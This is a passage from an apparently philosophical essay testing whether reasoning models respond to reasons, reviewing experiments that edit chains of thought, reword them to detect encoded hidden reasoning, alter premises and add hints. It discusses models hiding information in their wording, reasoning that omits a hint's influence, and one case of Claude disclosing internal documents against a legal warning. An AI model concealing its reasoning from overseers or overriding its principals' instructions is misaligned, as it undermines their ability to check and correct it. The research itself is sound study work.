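Von Recum and colleagues' models recovered from a wrong step nearly every time, while Theron's models, left to continue from their own first mistake with their confidence figures unchanged, reached the right answer in only 3% to 21% of continuations. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model could solve, while Theron kept those that a given model got right between 15% and 85% of the time. Another model wrote the errors in von Recum and colleagues' study, whereas Theron's models made their own. Von Recum and colleagues' models had also been trained to write long reasoning, and Theron's had not. Phi-4 appears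 in both studies, but von Recum and colleagues used versions made for reasoning. Because the studies differ in all these ways, they can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap in recovery.

However, models can fail to recover even on problems they reliably solve. Li and colleagues found that, before training, their models almost never recovered on such problems when a misleading passage replaced about a tenth of the chain. They also cite earlier work in which a short corrupted passage made strong maths models fail on questions they had answered correctly, and larger models sometimes failed more. These results probably differ from von Recum's because a single generic wrong step is easy to correct, whereas an adversary looking for a model's weak points can find a passage that the model will build on.

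The size of the edit matters for a similar reason. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step and kept all the correct reasoning before it, so the model had something to check the bad step against. Han and colleagues' models started with a complete argument for the wrong answer and no reasoning of their own. They often accepted the argument on questions about law or scientific papers, where they had no quick way to check it. In maths they could recalculate, and more often did.

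In these experiments, models notice some bad steps and miss others in a fairly predictable way. They are good at noticing text that doesn't belong and errors in calculations they can easily redo, but poor at noticing the errors they are most likely to make. Fischer and Ravizza would allow a few such failures, since regular receptivity doesn't have to be perfect. People also miss slips in their own writing that they would catch in someone else's.

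But a model's blind spot for its own mistakes is a problem for the theory, as was Tony's inability to see one person's pain as a reason. Because the theory assesses the whole mechanism, a model that caught most planted errors could count as regularly receptive, and so as reasons-responsive even when it couldn't recognise the error. Todd and Tognazzini try to repair the theory by asking whether the agent would recognise *the same reason* in some other scenario, but this doesn't obviously help. The models in Wu and colleagues' study often recognised a kind of error when someone had planted it but missed it when it arose naturally. Whether that counts as recognising the same reason depends on how finely we divide reasons up. If we divide them coarsely, a model may pass the test and still miss the errors that make its own answers wrong.

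## Rewording the reasoning without changing its content

If a researcher replaces "0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072" with "24% of 30% comes to 7.2%", the edit adds no new reason, so a process that responds to reasons should still reach 7.2%. This follows from Fischer and Ravizza's condition that an agent's recognition of reasons must form an understandable pattern. For example, an interviewer could not make sense of someone who refuses a concert ticket at "$5 million" but buys it at "five million dollars".

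A model that ignores its written reasoning will pass this test, because rewording the reasoning won't change its answer. A stable answer is therefore evidence that a model responds to reasons only if the answer depends on the written reasoning.

The simplest version of the test rewords the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested this on a range of models, including four Qwen3 models with and without long reasoning. On one set of questions, rewording caused the 0.6-billion-parameter model to miss 23.7% of the questions it had originally answered correctly when it answered without long reasoning, and 7.8% with it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 10.1% and 1.6%. The two larger models also did better with long reasoning, but only by two or three percentage points, a difference that may come from a few questions. Long reasoning also made all four models more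 accurate, and a model that finds a question easy is less likely to get it wrong when the wording changes.

### Looking for hidden codes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reworded models' chains of thought to look for encoded reasoning, or information hidden in the wording. They suggested that training on human preferences might produce it, either by rewarding correct answers while implicitly penalising length or by leading a model to disguise reasoning that people would mark down. If reasoning improved accuracy because of such hidden information, rewording would remove the information and accuracy would fall.

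The researchers gave a language model the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, and told it to reword them while conveying exactly the same information. This model didn't see the question, so it couldn't steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then continued from the reworded sentences and gave its answer. They didn't reword whole chains because the original model almost always states its answer in the last steps and could copy it from there.

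Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all of the eight tasks, however much of the chain they reworded. On most tasks, the share of answers that matched the model's original answer rose smoothly as they reworded more of the chain. The algebra and logic tasks, AQuA and LogiQA, were slight exceptions, with flatter curves at the start of six-sentence chains. If rewording part of the chain had disrupted a code hidden in its phrasing, the share of matching answers should have stayed flat or fallen.

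Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode information responsible for the accuracy gains. That is reasonable, but most of the evidence comes from AQuA, the only one of the eight tasks where reasoning raised accuracy by much. On the other seven, reasoning added little, so a hidden code in the phrasing couldn't have added much either, and rewording had almost no gain to remove.

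They also relied on the rewriting instruction to preserve the meaning and reported no separate check. In their printed example, the original reasoning has being waves as the *only* similarity between light and sound. The reworded version ends with the two being similar as waves but different in many fundamental ways. Losing "only" could matter in a multiple-choice question.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* uses tasks where reasoning matters much more. On its three tasks, which involve binary strings, dates and grids, a small model scored 15% to 18% without reasoning and over 90% with it. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3, to write its reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numerals and key words. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword whole chains. If p is the probability of the model's original answer after its own reasoning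 and p′ is the probability after the reworded version, their score is

Paraphrasability = (ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p).

A score of zero means rewording made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as p′ approaches zero. As expected, the coded model's scores fell below those of the same model before this training. The signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, so a weak signal doesn't rule out a code.

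The score is hard to interpret alone because it depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. A fall from 99% to 98%, from 90% to 81%, or from 50% to 25% gives about −0.33 each time. A very confident model can therefore look sensitive to wording when its behaviour has barely changed, although comparing it with its own earlier scores helps. The researchers reworded whole chains, so a score near zero could also mean that the model copied an answer stated in the chain, a problem Lanham and colleagues avoided. A second rewriter, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave similar scores, so the result isn't specific to one rewriter, but both could have changed the meaning of the reasoning.

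Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tests for hidden codes in the scratchpad, the text in which a model reasons, by training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to imitate reworded versions of its own scratchpads. The model's performance didn't fall, which is evidence that the ordinary content of the scratchpads is enough to teach a model to reason well. When tested, the trained model writes all its own reasoning and never has to continue from unfamiliar text, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the wording partway through a problem would affect it.

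### When rewording lowers accuracy

Von Recum and colleagues changed the wording partway through the reasoning of models trained to reason at length. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, rewrite everything up to the point of the edit, with instructions to keep all the information, leave no logical gaps and stop before any final answer. Unlike Lanham and colleagues' rewriter, this one saw the problem, so it could have improved the reasoning, which would tend to raise accuracy. But of the seven edits they tested, rewording lowered accuracy most consistently.

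The table shows success rates on the maths problems. The first column gives results for a comparison case, in which the same outside model added one correct step a tenth of the way through the chain. The last column compares the chain's length with the original's.

| Model | Correct step added at 10% | First 10% reworded | First 90% reworded | Change in length after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
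| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | 94.5% | −37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | 97.3% | −60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | 96.2% | −61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | 96.9% | −62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | 97.1% | −35% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 94.4% | +238% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | 91.8% | +331% |
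| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% | −44% |

Compared with adding a correct step, early rewording lowered the scores of the five distilled models by 6 to 18 points and Nemotron's by 19, while the other three models lost less than one point. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost 16 points while QwQ, which has the same number of parameters, lost almost nothing. Distillation might tie a model more closely to its teacher's style, but these results can't show that.

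Von Recum and colleagues write that rewording shortened the reasoning by about 60% for most models. In their full results, it shortened the reasoning by that much for only three of the nine models and made it far longer for two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Nemotron. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote far more after every kind of edit, but Nemotron wrote only 9% more after a correct step, so Nemotron's increase seems to come from the rewording.

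Rewording also reduced expressions of doubt. They normally appear in 15.3% of sentences, but appeared in 6.8% of the reworded sentences and 7.6% of those the models wrote next. The models seem to have continued in the rewriter's more confident tone.

Rewording the first 90% of a chain did much less harm than rewording the first 10%, although it replaced far more text. This counts against a hidden code, because the longer rewrite should have destroyed more of it. The harm probably comes mainly through the reasoning the model writes after the edit, and there is more of that when the edit is early.

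### Style or lost doubts

The loss may mean that these models respond to style when they should respond to content. Von Recum and colleagues support this reading with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations. In later layers, it could tell reworded reasoning from the model's own with 99.6% accuracy. They suggest that models represent their native style differently and may prefer it. *Shape of Thought* reports a related effect in training, where rewording human-written reasoning to bring it closer to a model's own style improved the model's performance, even though the content stayed much the same.

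The classifier result shows that the activations contain information about the style, but the model may not use that information. Models also seem unable to report it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. They altered the first half of some chains, left others alone, and warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning. The models detected rewording at rates close to chance.

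In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed and how, and asked them to find it. On a set of difficult exam questions, all four models found a reworded step only a few per cent of the time, but found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. Missing a change of wording is not a failure of receptivity. The low detection rate for reworded steps also makes it less likely that rewording lowers accuracy by making a model suspect tampering. But the study tested only detection, not whether the models' answers changed, and it used different models from von Recum and colleagues.

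The other reading is that the rewriter did change the content. If someone working through a long sum puts a question mark beside a figure they aren't sure of, and a friend copies out the notes without it, every number is the same, but the notes no longer contain a reason to check that figure. In a chain of thought, a sentence such as "Did I set up the equations right?" could also be a reason to check.

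In an example from von Recum and colleagues, rewording changed the content of the reasoning. In the two-digit number problem, the model considered splitting the number into digits, then raised the possibility of a simpler way and wrote "Let me see." The rewriter turned this open question into a decision to use the number directly, for simplicity.

Their checks on meaning would probably not catch such changes. They compared 100 reworded chains with the originals by hand and had GPT-5.1 judge another 100 from each subject. GPT-5.1 found 93% of the chains equivalent in maths, 98% in science and 92% in logic. But it judged only whether the reasoning steps were logically equivalent, so a chain could lose every expression of doubt and still pass. Rewriting errors are unlikely to explain the whole loss of accuracy. Even if 7% of the maths rewrites were faulty and all of them led to wrong answers,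 accuracy would fall by at most seven points, and several models lost more than twice that.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the harm from rewording to the loss of expressed doubt, which they argue leads models to stop too early. Their test of adding "Wait" after the edit gives this some support. On the logic problems, the added word raised the success rate by 3.0 points after rewording at the 10% mark, compared with 0.6 points after a correct added step. The small gain doesn't count strongly against their explanation, because one word is a poor substitute for all the doubts the rewriter removed.

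Stopping too early may account for the accuracy loss in the distilled models, but it can't be the whole explanation. After rewording, QwQ wrote 44% less and lost almost no accuracy, while Nemotron wrote more than three times as much as usual and lost a great deal.

The second reading also holds only if the doubts are a good guide to where the reasoning might be wrong. The stated confidence of Theron's models was a poor guide to this. If the doubts in von Recum and colleagues' chains were an equally poor guide, they would be a habit that keeps a model working, and removing them would not remove reasons. The loss would then be closer to a response to style, even though the removed words sound like reasons.

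### An experiment to separate them

Von Recum and colleagues changed the style and removed the doubts in the same edit. A better experiment would make these changes separately, on the distilled models where the loss was large.

| Edit to the early reasoning | If style causes the loss | If the missing doubts cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword everything but keep each doubt in place, equally strong | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
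| Keep the original wording but delete the doubts | Accuracy mostly holds | Accuracy falls |
| Reword everything and delete the doubts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Checkers would have to compare the strength and position of each doubt in the original and reworded text, as well as the logic. Researchers could also have the tested model write the rewording, to keep it close to the model's usual style. If accuracy then held when the doubts were kept but fell when they were deleted, a change in style would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

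Deleting expressions of doubt from a chain of thought could lower accuracy just because the model then does less work. To test whether the doubts act as reasons, researchers could keep the same number but move them from steps that are likely to be wrong to steps that are likely to be right. They could estimate how likely each step is to be right by restarting the model from it many times. If accuracy fell after the move, the model would be using the doubts to decide what to check. If accuracy stayed the same, the doubts would help equally wherever they appeared.

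## Changing the premises of the problem

Of the four kinds of edit, only changing a fact in the question gives a model a good reason to change its answer. This edit therefore comes closest to testing Fischer and Ravizza's question of what an agent would do if the reasons were different and the same kind of mechanism operated.

The television question from Lanham and colleagues is easy to alter in this way. Raising the share of television owners who have at least four sets from 24% to 52% changes the answer from 7.2% to 15.6% (0.52 × 0.30 = 0.156). Since 15.6% was already one of the wrong options, nothing else in the question has to change. A researcher could also keep the 24% and raise the share of owners from 30% to 65%, which again gives 15.6% (0.24 × 0.65). A model that answers 7.2% to the original and 15.6% to both altered versions seems to be using both figures.

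Because the researcher edits only the question, the model writes all of its own reasoning and has no inserted sentence to detect. The mechanism is therefore more likely to stay the same than when researchers insert an error into the reasoning. But if the model correctly switched its answer to 15.6%, that wouldn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer.

Other edits look similar but call for different responses:

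- If 52% appears only in the reasoning, as with the inserted errors described earlier, the correct answer is still 7.2%.
- If the researcher deletes the sentence containing 24%, the question has no answer. The remaining figure shows only that the answer can't exceed 30%, and all five options are below that. The model should point out that information is missing.
- If the researcher adds that a professor favours 4.67%, the figures in the question still give 7.2%, and the model can check them for itself.

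### Problems whose old solution no longer works

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each, changing as little text as possible. A simple edit, like the switch to 52%, changes the answer but not the method, while a hard edit makes the original method fail. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 18 models they tested.

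| Model | Original problems | After a simple edit | After a hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Simple edits hardly affected the two reasoning models at the top of the table, so these models do respond when the numbers change. By contrast, the accuracy of MetaMath, a smaller model specialised in maths, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after simple edits to problems from the MATH training set. On problems from the test set, its accuracy was 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. MetaMath had probably memorised many of the problems it seemed able to solve.

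Hard edits lowered every model's accuracy, but the drop could come from the harder maths in the new problems. The wrong answers are better evidence that models missed the change. In one original problem, someone picks three people at random from ten at a round table, and the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, someone picks the three in order, and the question is how likely the first is to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must sit in the middle, so the answer is a third as large, 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new conditions correctly but took them to mean only that all three sat together, and answered 1/12.

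Claude solved this problem in half of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten failures followed the old pattern. From reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These are rough figures from a small sample, but they suggest that a model can write down a new condition without accounting for its effect on the answer.

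In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure in 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle changes the famous problem in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. The rabbits are now permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected the plain reading as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as *temporarily* infertile, and used the Fibonacci sequence anyway. In another case, a model was told that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem and treated the statement as a typo.

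Suspecting a typo is a poor reason to ignore a sentence whose only purpose is to rule out the familiar reading. The suspicion itself can be reasonable, and a person who knew the famous rabbit puzzle might share it.

To separate understanding a condition from acting on it, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of a response had taken in the new condition. They then calculated accuracy on those responses only:

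accuracy given understanding = correct responses that took in the condition / all responses that took in the condition.

On altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised the changed condition in 81.8% of responses and got 49.2% of those right. The non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised it less often (75.6%) but got 59.1% of those right. On altered MATH problems, both models recognised the changed condition about 70% of the time, and QwQ was again less accurate on those responses (47.6% against 56.0%). QwQ's results look like better receptivity with worse reactivity, but the margins of error are six to eight percentage points, and some of the wrong answers must be ordinary mathematical mistakes.

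*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar problem with logic puzzles. The best of its 11 models were almost perfect on well-known puzzles but much worse on slightly altered ones, and prompting them to think in a structured way only partly closed the gap. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes research in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to distinguish questions that seemed impossible and needed a clever answer from ones they could take literally. One of the questions was how a driver could see a cow on an unlit road with no moon and no headlights.

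These results make it less clear that a model uses a single mechanism. If it recalls a solution when the wording is familiar and calculates one when it isn't, we could say that it has two mechanisms. Its success on new problems would then not be evidence that it responds to reasons on familiar-looking ones. If we count both as one mechanism, the errors on altered puzzles are gaps in its receptivity to reasons, and we have to ask whether they are too regular to be occasional lapses.

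### Premises that contradict what the model has learned

A premise may also conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, an argument might state that all pigs are birds and all birds can fly, and conclude that all pigs can fly. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, most of them not reasoning models, on six sets of logic and reading problems and told them to reason only from the premises.

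The researchers built their own set of 1,800 problems by starting from true relations, such as that all Siamese are cats, and inverting half of them. Across all six sets, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. Negation widened this gap, but adding steps to the argument did not. The gap was small for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; so B", but about 32 points for "A or B; not A; so B".

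Joishy and colleagues report this gap for valid arguments, where the correct response is to accept the conclusion, so some of the gap could come from a general tendency to reject statements that sound false. The same tendency would improve a model's score on invalid arguments with false conclusions. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people belief bias.

The researchers then asked the model whether a key statement was true in reality before asking it to solve the problem. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, but the benefit disappeared when they put both requests in one prompt. They argue that acknowledging the conflict separately helps the model keep what it knows apart from the problem's premises. They also found that planning and calculation became more important in the reasoning and recalling facts less important. This fits their explanation,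 but asking an unrelated question first would show whether any extra step helps.

The result suggests that the models can often reason from false premises when something prompts them to notice the conflict, but don't reliably do so unprompted. Similarly, Theron's models used doubt that he supplied but rarely expressed it at the right moment themselves. The prompted success is evidence that a model's ordinary reasoning responds to reasons only if the extra question doesn't create a different mechanism.

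### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed information needed to answer questions. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes 540 metres a week. If the number of sprints, their length or the number of sessions is missing, there is no single correct answer. The researchers removed a figure from 582 GSM8K questions and wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). They counted a response as abstaining if it pointed out the missing information and either declined to answer or asked for it.

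GPT-4o, acting as judge, also checked whether each model's reasoning ever expressed doubt that the question was solvable. The table compares how often three reasoning models expressed this doubt with how often they abstained.

| Model | Formulas: suspected | Formulas: abstained | GSM8K: suspected | GSM8K: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 6.0% | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 100% | 42.0% | 83.3% | 24.6% |
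| S1.1-32B | 100% | 18.0% | 100% | 16.0% |

A fourth model, QwQ-32B, expressed suspicion about every formula but never abstained. On the GSM8K questions, DeepSeek-R1 first expressed suspicion around the second step but still wrote an average of 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the complete questions.

This is the clearest case in these experiments of receptivity without reactivity. Like the basketball fan with his deadline, the models seem to recognise a sufficient reason to stop and then carry on. DeepSeek-R1's doubts were a response to the missing information. It used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 4 times per response on the complete questions and about 45 times on the incomplete ones, a far larger rise than the increase in length would explain. This answers the objection that reasoning models express doubt so often that a judge might find some in almost any response.

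The abstention rates may understate how well the models acted on those doubts. A response such as "assuming he runs three times a week, the answer is 540 metres" would not count as abstaining, although it might be the most useful reply. Fan and colleagues suggest that training encourages models to keep looking for an answer by rewarding correct, well-formatted ones. They also report that models not trained for reasoning abstained more, but on GSM8K, GPT-4o abstained 46.9% of the time and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, 55.7%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

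### Hints

Hint experiments leave the facts of a question alone and add a cue that points to one answer. *Lie to Me* gave 12 reasoning models 498 exam questions with hints towards a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Depending on the model, they switched to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs. When they switched, they acknowledged the hint's influence in their reasoning 69.7% of the time. This fell to 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the option before. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues with similar hints, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference partly to its more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More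 Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 59% of the time and a DeepSeek model without reasoning training 7%. Following a hint can be reasonable, since a professor's opinion is some evidence about the answer. But when the reasoning leaves the hint out, a reader can't tell that the answer depended on it.

### Choices of action

Moral questions are closer than maths to Fischer and Ravizza's subject, but several tests that use them change only details that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a language model to delete a background sentence from a dilemma or change one trivial detail, such as the weather. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts irrelevant text before a moral scenario. *MoReBench* (2025) instead grades written moral reasoning against a checklist, which includes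 whether the model identified facts that would overturn its conclusion. Few experiments seem to alter a morally relevant fact and check whether the model's choice changes.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran one with nine models. Each model played an automated agent that had to take an action or hold back, in one of three scenarios:

- A chemical site is leaking, and the agent's instructions are to wait for a legal review before intervening.
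- A confused elderly customer has turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and the company wants the agent to recommend upgrades.
- A customer asks a financial company's agent what data it collects, and the agent is supposed to link to the privacy policy instead of answering directly.

The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. In the basic version, both choices are defensible. Other versions clearly favor one choice or the other. At the chemical site, for instance, a manager gives permission to intervene in one version, and intervening turns out to be unnecessary in another.

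The settled versions come closest to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by a sufficient reason. Libert and colleagues score them as P = 2c − 1, where c is the share of trials in which the model makes the right choice. Half the trials favour acting and half favour holding back, so the score is equivalent to

P = P(acts | reasons favour acting) − P(acts | reasons favour holding back).

This has the same form as the discrimination score proposed earlier for inserted steps, so a model that always acts or never acts scores 0.

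In the privacy scenario, GPT-5.4 scored 1.0, so it made the right choice every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, or right about 72% of the time. In some transcripts, Claude insisted on giving the customer details from internal documents even after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. In the basic version, Claude had disclosed the details almost every time, while GPT-5.4's choices were inconsistent.

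Libert and colleagues combine P with measures of consistency into an overall competence score, on which Claude gets 0.81 for this scenario and GPT-5.4 gets 0.41. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, GPT-5.4 would do better. The basic version deliberately contains no sufficient reason for either choice, so a model that chooses inconsistently there isn't ignoring a sufficient reason. Claude, however, ignored decisive reasons when it had them.

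Raising the stakes usually moved the models' choices in one direction or left them unchanged. Claude recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost a trivial fee, and the rate fell to 2% as the price rose to half the customer's monthly pension. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. In one scenario, with the stakes held fixed, rewording the same facts changed how often Claude acted by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between wordings in at least one case. These are each model's largest gaps, but a choice that depends so heavily on wording is hard to fit into an understandable pattern.

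The researchers scored only the action, not the reasoning before it, so their scores can't show whether a model that didn't act on a decisive reason had recognised it. A follow-up study could adapt Fan and colleagues' comparison of suspicion with abstention to find out.

In the main scenarios of *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), two patients need the same kidney, and one has harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. The researchers varied whether this patient had stopped after the diagnosis and whether they had known the risks. They asked 12 models, some with and without extended reasoning, both how responsible this patient was and who should get the kidney.

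The models rated responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average on a five-point scale, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. The models attributed much less responsibility when the patient had no access to information about the risks, and they were more sensitive to this than people. Fischer and Ravizza also treat ignorance as an excuse, so the models were responding to a fact that matters on their theory. But most people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models usually chose at random.

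The models seem to have treated the patient's conduct as a reason to hold the patient responsible, but not as a reason to deny treatment. They said that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of past behaviour. For most model families, extended reasoning brought the responsibility ratings closer to people's but, if anything, made random allocation more common. These results fit a consistent view about fairness better than another failure to act on a recognised reason.

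## How much counterfactual sensitivity reflection requires

A pocket calculator changes its answers correctly when its inputs change, though it doesn't reflect, and a person can reflect for an hour and keep the same opinion. So counting changed answers can't settle whether a model is reflecting. How much sensitivity reflection requires depends first on what reflection is, and philosophers use the word in at least three senses.

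### Three senses of reflection

In the loosest sense, reflecting means working through what one already believes about a question. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, defines reflection as the capacity to direct attention to one's own beliefs, and argues that step-by-step prompting gets language models to do something like this. Her example is Google's PaLM, which was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample problem with only its answer, PaLM answered 50. Nagel guesses that it copied a surface pattern, because the sample answer was one more than the sum of the sample's numbers, and 50 is one more than 23 + 20 + 6. When the sample answer included its steps, PaLM wrote steps too and got the correct answer, 9.

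PaLM could already do each of these small sums separately, and it used the steps to apply what it knew to the question. On the GSM8K maths problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score from 12.5% to 43.0%. Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020), in *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection*, also defend a broad notion of reflection that includes slow, deliberate thinking and the use of memory.

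In a stricter sense, reflecting means examining a particular belief or step in order to improve it, after another person or one's own doubts have challenged it. Nagel tested this on GPT-4 with a problem about how many pizzas to order for a school tournament. Left alone, the model reasoned its way to the right answer, 39, and then explained accurately how it had got there. When she made it answer in one short sentence, it said 61. Asked to explain that answer, it calculated 41, called its earlier figure a mistake, made a further "correction" and finished on 64, which was even further from the right answer than 61. She concludes that reflection in chatbots, as in people, is especially bad when something has already gone wrong.

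So on her account, language models reflect in the loose sense but mostly not in the stricter one. But she wrote in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and reasoning models often revisit their own steps without being asked.

The most demanding sense of reflection is endorsing one's own reasons. Harry Frankfurt, whose cases opened the discussion of control without alternatives, applied this idea to desires. Someone who wants chocolate cake may or may not want that desire to move them, and on his view the desire becomes fully theirs only when they endorse it. Paul Boghossian similarly holds that a thinker draws an inference only if they take the premises to justify the conclusion, which Millière and Buckner (2026) call his "Taking Condition" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject such accounts because they exclude unconscious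 reasoning and the reasoning of animals.

Editing experiments can provide little evidence about endorsement, because a model can write "these premises support the conclusion" after any premises. The experiments provide more evidence about working through beliefs and examining steps.

### What reasoning models do when they check their work

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly by DeepSeek-R1, into seventeen categories. Four of these count as reflection: checking for errors, asking what would have happened otherwise, working out why an attempt failed, and changing strategy as a result. Models mostly checked for errors and seldom did the other three.

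One of the rarer passages shows fuller reflection. A geometry problem gave the area of part of a triangle as 288, but the coordinates for drawing the figure implied an area of 81 for the whole triangle. The model noticed the contradiction, worked out that the coordinates were only for the drawing, and started again without them.

The models' checks after reaching an answer were much poorer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

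Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger study, *First Try Matters*. (This is a different group from the Kang and colleagues who edited three-digit sums.) The study collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

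The 90% figure is weaker evidence against the checks than it looks, because even a perfect checker would confirm every correct answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and it checks each answer once, catching half its errors. It would confirm 90 answers in every 100, 80 right and 10 wrong. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence that the checks are weak. If first answers were wrong 20% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean that checking corrected, on net, about one error in six. This estimate still leaves out mistakes the model caught before it first stated an answer.

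These are also models from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues report that the newer MiniMax-M2 monitored itself more effectively.

### No second-order magic

People may not do much better. Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, argues that common sense and philosophy greatly overrate reflection. People who examine a belief recall supporting evidence more easily than contrary evidence, so they tend to become more confident without becoming more accurate.

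His most striking evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness. Participants choose between two options, such as strawberry and grape jam, and the experimenter then asks some of them why they chose the one they turned down. Very few notice. The rest fluently justify the false choice, in as much detail and as cogently as people explaining their real choices. This is close to an editing experiment on humans, with the false choice in place of the inserted step.

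Elsewhere, in passages that Nagel quotes, Kornblith writes that there is "no second-order magic". Thoughts about one's own thoughts sometimes respond to reasons and sometimes don't, like thoughts about anything else. Far more often than not, he says, reflection produces "little more than a ratification" of what the person already believed.

Nagel agrees that someone who reached a belief by sound reasoning will not become more accurate by retracing the steps. But setting the steps out lets other people check them, and she thinks reflection is useful mainly in argument with others. On the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, small groups do far better than people working alone, even when the discussion starts from two wrong answers.

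Both could be right, since Kornblith is mostly describing what reflection does for someone thinking alone. His point about second-order thoughts also matters even if we reject his pessimism. If he is right about them, a model doesn't respond to reasons merely by discussing its own reasoning, and we have to ask separately how sensitive that reasoning is to them.

### Four candidate requirements

Consider all the circumstances in which there would be sufficient reason for a different conclusion and the same kind of process would operate. A theory of reflection could require any of the following:

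- **No sensitivity:** the process may count as reflection even if it would reach the same conclusion in all of them.
- **Some sensitivity:** it would change its conclusion, because of the reason, in at least one.
- **A regular pattern:** it would do so across many of them, in a way that makes sense to an observer, with room for mistakes.
- **Full sensitivity:** it would do so in every one.

Four cases help to test these.

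| Case | What would change the conclusion | How sensitive is it? | Is it reflecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers 5 to "2 + 3" even when its edited reasoning says 6 | A change in the question, but nothing in the reasoning | Fully to the question, not at all to the reasoning | No, it seems to be recalling |
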